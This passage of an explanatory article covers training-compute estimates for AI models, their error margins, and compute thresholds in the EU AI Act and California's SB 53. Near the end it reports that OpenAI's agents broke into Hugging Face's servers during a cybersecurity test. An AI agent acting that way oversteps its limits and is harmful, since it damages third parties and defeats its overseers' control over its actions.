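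change in slope = error × (final year − middle year) / sum of squared distances from the middle year

A tenfold error is one order of magnitude. Suppose compute appears to grow 4.4-fold a year, but every estimate for the final year is ten times too high:

| Years in the fit | Change in slope, in orders of magnitude per year | Corrected growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2026 | 1 × 8 / 408 = 0.02 | 4.2-fold |
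| 2023 to 2026 | 1 × 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 | 2.2-fold |

The same error would change the doubling time over the longer period only from 5.6 to 5.8 months, but would double the apparent growth rate over the shorter one. The data can therefore support claims about growth since 2010 much better than claims that growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

Even the long trend depends on which models have figures. Random errors partly cancel out across many models, but the effect of missing models doesn't. If developers stop disclosing details of their largest models first, growth will look slower than it is. If outsiders keep mistaking better algorithms for more compute, their estimates will make growth look faster than it is.

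For a single recent model, no other dots average out the error. With tenfold uncertainty in either direction, the estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 would become a range from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26. At the top, GPT-5 would match the estimate for Grok 4, and at the bottom it would have used a hundredth as much. The range also includes the most important legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26. Anyone who needs the compute of one model should read the notes behind its dot and use the whole range.

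## How the charts are used in debates over compute thresholds

Several laws require extra oversight for AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. On Our World in Data's chart, each threshold would be a horizontal line, with the models it covers above it.

Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company providing the model must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The company may argue that its model poses no such risk. In July 2025 the Commission added a guideline with a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Our World in Data's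 counts of large-scale models also start at 10^23 FLOP, but they include specialised systems, such as protein models, that the guideline doesn't cover.

The usual compute threshold in the United States is 10^26 operations. It appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule of January 2025, but neither is in effect today. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is in effect. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according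 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | On the older chart, in petaFLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guideline on general-purpose models | 10^23 | 100 million | In use, as an indication |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | 10 billion | Duties began in August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 100 billion | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
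| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | 100 billion | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 100 billion | In force since January 2026 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. It also spells out "FLOPs" as floating-point operations per second, a common mix-up that makes it impossible to find a legal threshold on the chart.

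### Who uses the charts and who uses the data

The charts mostly reach general readers. A 2023 TIME article on the pace of AI progress, for example, credited charts to "Epoch via Our World in Data". People who work on compute thresholds tend to cite Epoch AI directly. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), explaining SB 53 to clients, cited an Epoch AI projection to show how few models the law would cover at first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) marks the European and American thresholds on a plot of rising training compute and cites Epoch AI for the growth rate.

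The scatter plot shows roughly where a model stands relative to a threshold, but Our World in Data's counting charts use only the 10^23 line, so anyone who wants to count models above 10^25 or 10^26 needs the underlying file. Neither the AI Act nor Order 14110 cites the charts or Epoch AI's data as the source of its threshold.

### How many models cross each line

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, who took the counts from Epoch AI. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

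| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI, which Kumar and Manning expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from the growth of training compute in Epoch AI's data. They gave the first rate three times the weight of the second, a choice they call subjective. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then decided how much of this went to the largest run and spread the rest over smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

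Those proportions explain why the counts speed up. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the training compute. When the largest runs first pass a fixed compute threshold, only one or two models are above it. A few years later, all the models in the group behind them have passed it too, and each year adds more models than the last.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the largest run from spending on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of training, then drew the other models from the historical distribution of training compute relative to the largest run. The median was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gave 10 and 61, and an aggressive one gave 80 and 528. Growth at a constant percentage rate between the two median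 figures would put the total at about 118 at the start of 2029. That is above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but inside their interval. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same database.

A law could cover more or fewer models than either total. Epoch AI counted each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, count as one model in the projection, though a regulator might count them as two. The projection also covers only notable models, which matters most at the lower thresholds. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU wouldn't regulate a model available only in China, and that it was unclear whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose.

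The start of 2027 is weeks away, but the projection for that date still can't be checked properly because most leading models of the past year have no compute figure. The available evidence suggests a result on the low side. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that rate would have led to about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, and no model in the data came near that. Anthropic also stated that most of its 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, including several that an outsider would naturally have placed above it.

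### The chance that one model is over a line

Counting dots above a line treats every estimate as exact. Take an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI gives for GPT-5. Suppose the error is lognormal, so that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the estimate. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. For an entry labeled Likely, which should be accurate within a factor of ten:

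standard deviation = log₁₀(10) / 1.645 = 0.61 orders of magnitude

The 10^25 line is log₁₀(5) = 0.70 orders of magnitude below the estimate, or 1.15 standard deviations. The 10^26 line is log₁₀(2) = 0.30 above it, or 0.50 standard deviations. The bell curve turns these distances into probabilities, and the same steps work for the other labels:

| Label on an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 |
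|---|---|---|
| Confident | 99% | 15% |
| Likely | 87% | 31% |
| Speculative | 78% | 37% |

So readers of the chart can conclude with some confidence that such a model is over the European threshold, but they can't rule out that it is also over the Californian one. Ten models like this, all labeled Likely, would add no dots above 10^26, even though on average about three of them would belong there. Adding up each model's probability of being over 10^26 therefore gives a better estimate of how many models are over it than counting dots does.

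This only works if the estimates are right on average. Kaplan thinks public estimates of Claude's compute have been too high. If the estimate in the example were typically double the true value, the chances for a Likely entry would drop to 74% and 16%.

The AI Act and the chart can also count compute differently. Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, while Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining compute, an unusually large share. If a model charted at 9 × 10^24 FLOP used another 25% for synthetic data, its total under the Act would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, though the chart would show it below.

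A developer can still tell from its own records whether a law applies to it. The uncertainty affects outsiders who want to check.

### The case for using compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for a limited purpose. They see training compute as an "initial filter", a cheap way to find models that deserve a closer look. They argue that a developer's obligations for a particular danger should then depend mainly on tests of what the model can do.

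Much of the case for compute thresholds is about timing. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually end up with a weaker model.

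Outsiders with access to the hardware can also verify a model's training compute. An Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At a more realistic 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 130,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips for three months. A cloud company would notice a customer using that many chips, and could confirm the amount of compute without learning anything about the model's design.

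Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. In 2024 they recommended that thresholds count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much, and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of. That recommendation is now outdated because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning. The AI Act and SB 53 both count it, which looks like the better choice today. But Heim and Koessler's practical concern still applies, because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same base model and someone has to keep track of the total compute.

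### Where compute and capability come apart

Epoch AI made three objections to current thresholds in an article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google has an interest in the matter because it is one of the companies these laws regulate, but whether the objections are right depends on the evidence.

The most serious problem with compute thresholds is that some kinds of training add much more capability than others for the same amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 reasoning model scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. If a base model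 took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, reasoning training that added 10% would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^25. The model would become far more capable but stay below SB 53's threshold.

The o1 comparison is imperfect because OpenAI never confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and because some of o1's gain comes from longer reasoning before each answer rather than from training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning. That training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

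Another objection is that the total leaves out some compute. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, for instance, most rules count only the smaller model's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The models that grade answers during reinforcement learning also use compute that current rules don't count.

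The last objection is that web search, coding tools and longer thinking time all improve a model's results without adding any training compute. Lawmakers could at least partly answer the other two objections by counting more kinds of compute, but they cannot answer this one with any counting rule, because the gain comes after training has ended.

Even so, the article doesn't call for scrapping thresholds. It says compute remains useful for choosing which models to examine, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position. The disagreement is about how long thresholds will keep identifying the right models, which depends on how fast methods improve.

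### Which way the line should move

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Lawmakers who want to catch every model above a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering the compute threshold.

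A lawmaker who wants to regulate only the handful of leading developers would have to raise the threshold, since the forecasts above show dozens of models passing 10^26. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it in either direction. A regulator might also raise it after learning that the models just above it are harmless. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same tension between burdening harmless models with a broad definition and missing dangerous ones with a narrow definition. A single number can't serve both aims for long, and much of the argument over where to set it is about which aim the law has.

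One way to keep the number of covered models steady is to tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But applying the rule requires knowing the size of the largest run. If it is Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If a developer has secretly trained a model with five times as much compute as Grok 4, GPT-5 is well below the threshold. Developers also couldn't be sure, before starting a run, whether the rule would apply to it.

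Some developers are considering measures other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better pretraining methods can lower loss even when the number of operations stays the same. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't reflect the gains behind Epoch AI's strongest objection. Outsiders also can't estimate loss from a company's chips and budget, as they can with compute.

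### California's review and the 10^25 proposal

California must review the definitions in its AI law every year, and the first recommendations from its Department of Technology are due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but on the third only if the person checking has access to the chips, because estimates from public information are too imprecise to settle close cases. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope that the compute and revenue tests give the law, but acknowledges that the definition of a frontier model needs work.

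The review became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. Later that month OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

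Snow's remark doesn't make clear which threshold the hack failed to meet. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone left the incident out of scope, IT之家 reported. That is plausible, since the reporting duty covers only frontier models. But the law is also aimed at catastrophes, which National Law Review describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage from one incident. If the hack didn't cause enough harm to qualify, a lower compute threshold wouldn't have made it reportable.

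A separate state report in November, prepared with outside experts, recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Standards that apply to every company would make the exact compute threshold less important.

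Anthropic wants to lower the compute threshold. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

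The proposed threshold of 10^25 would match the European one, and if California kept its revenue test, small developers would still be exempt from the heaviest duties. In April 2025, the lower threshold would have covered 30 models instead of two. By the end of 2028, on Kumar and Manning's median projections, it would cover only about twice as many models as the current threshold, because about half of the models above 10^25 will also have passed 10^26. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress, and more than three years have passed since Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold.
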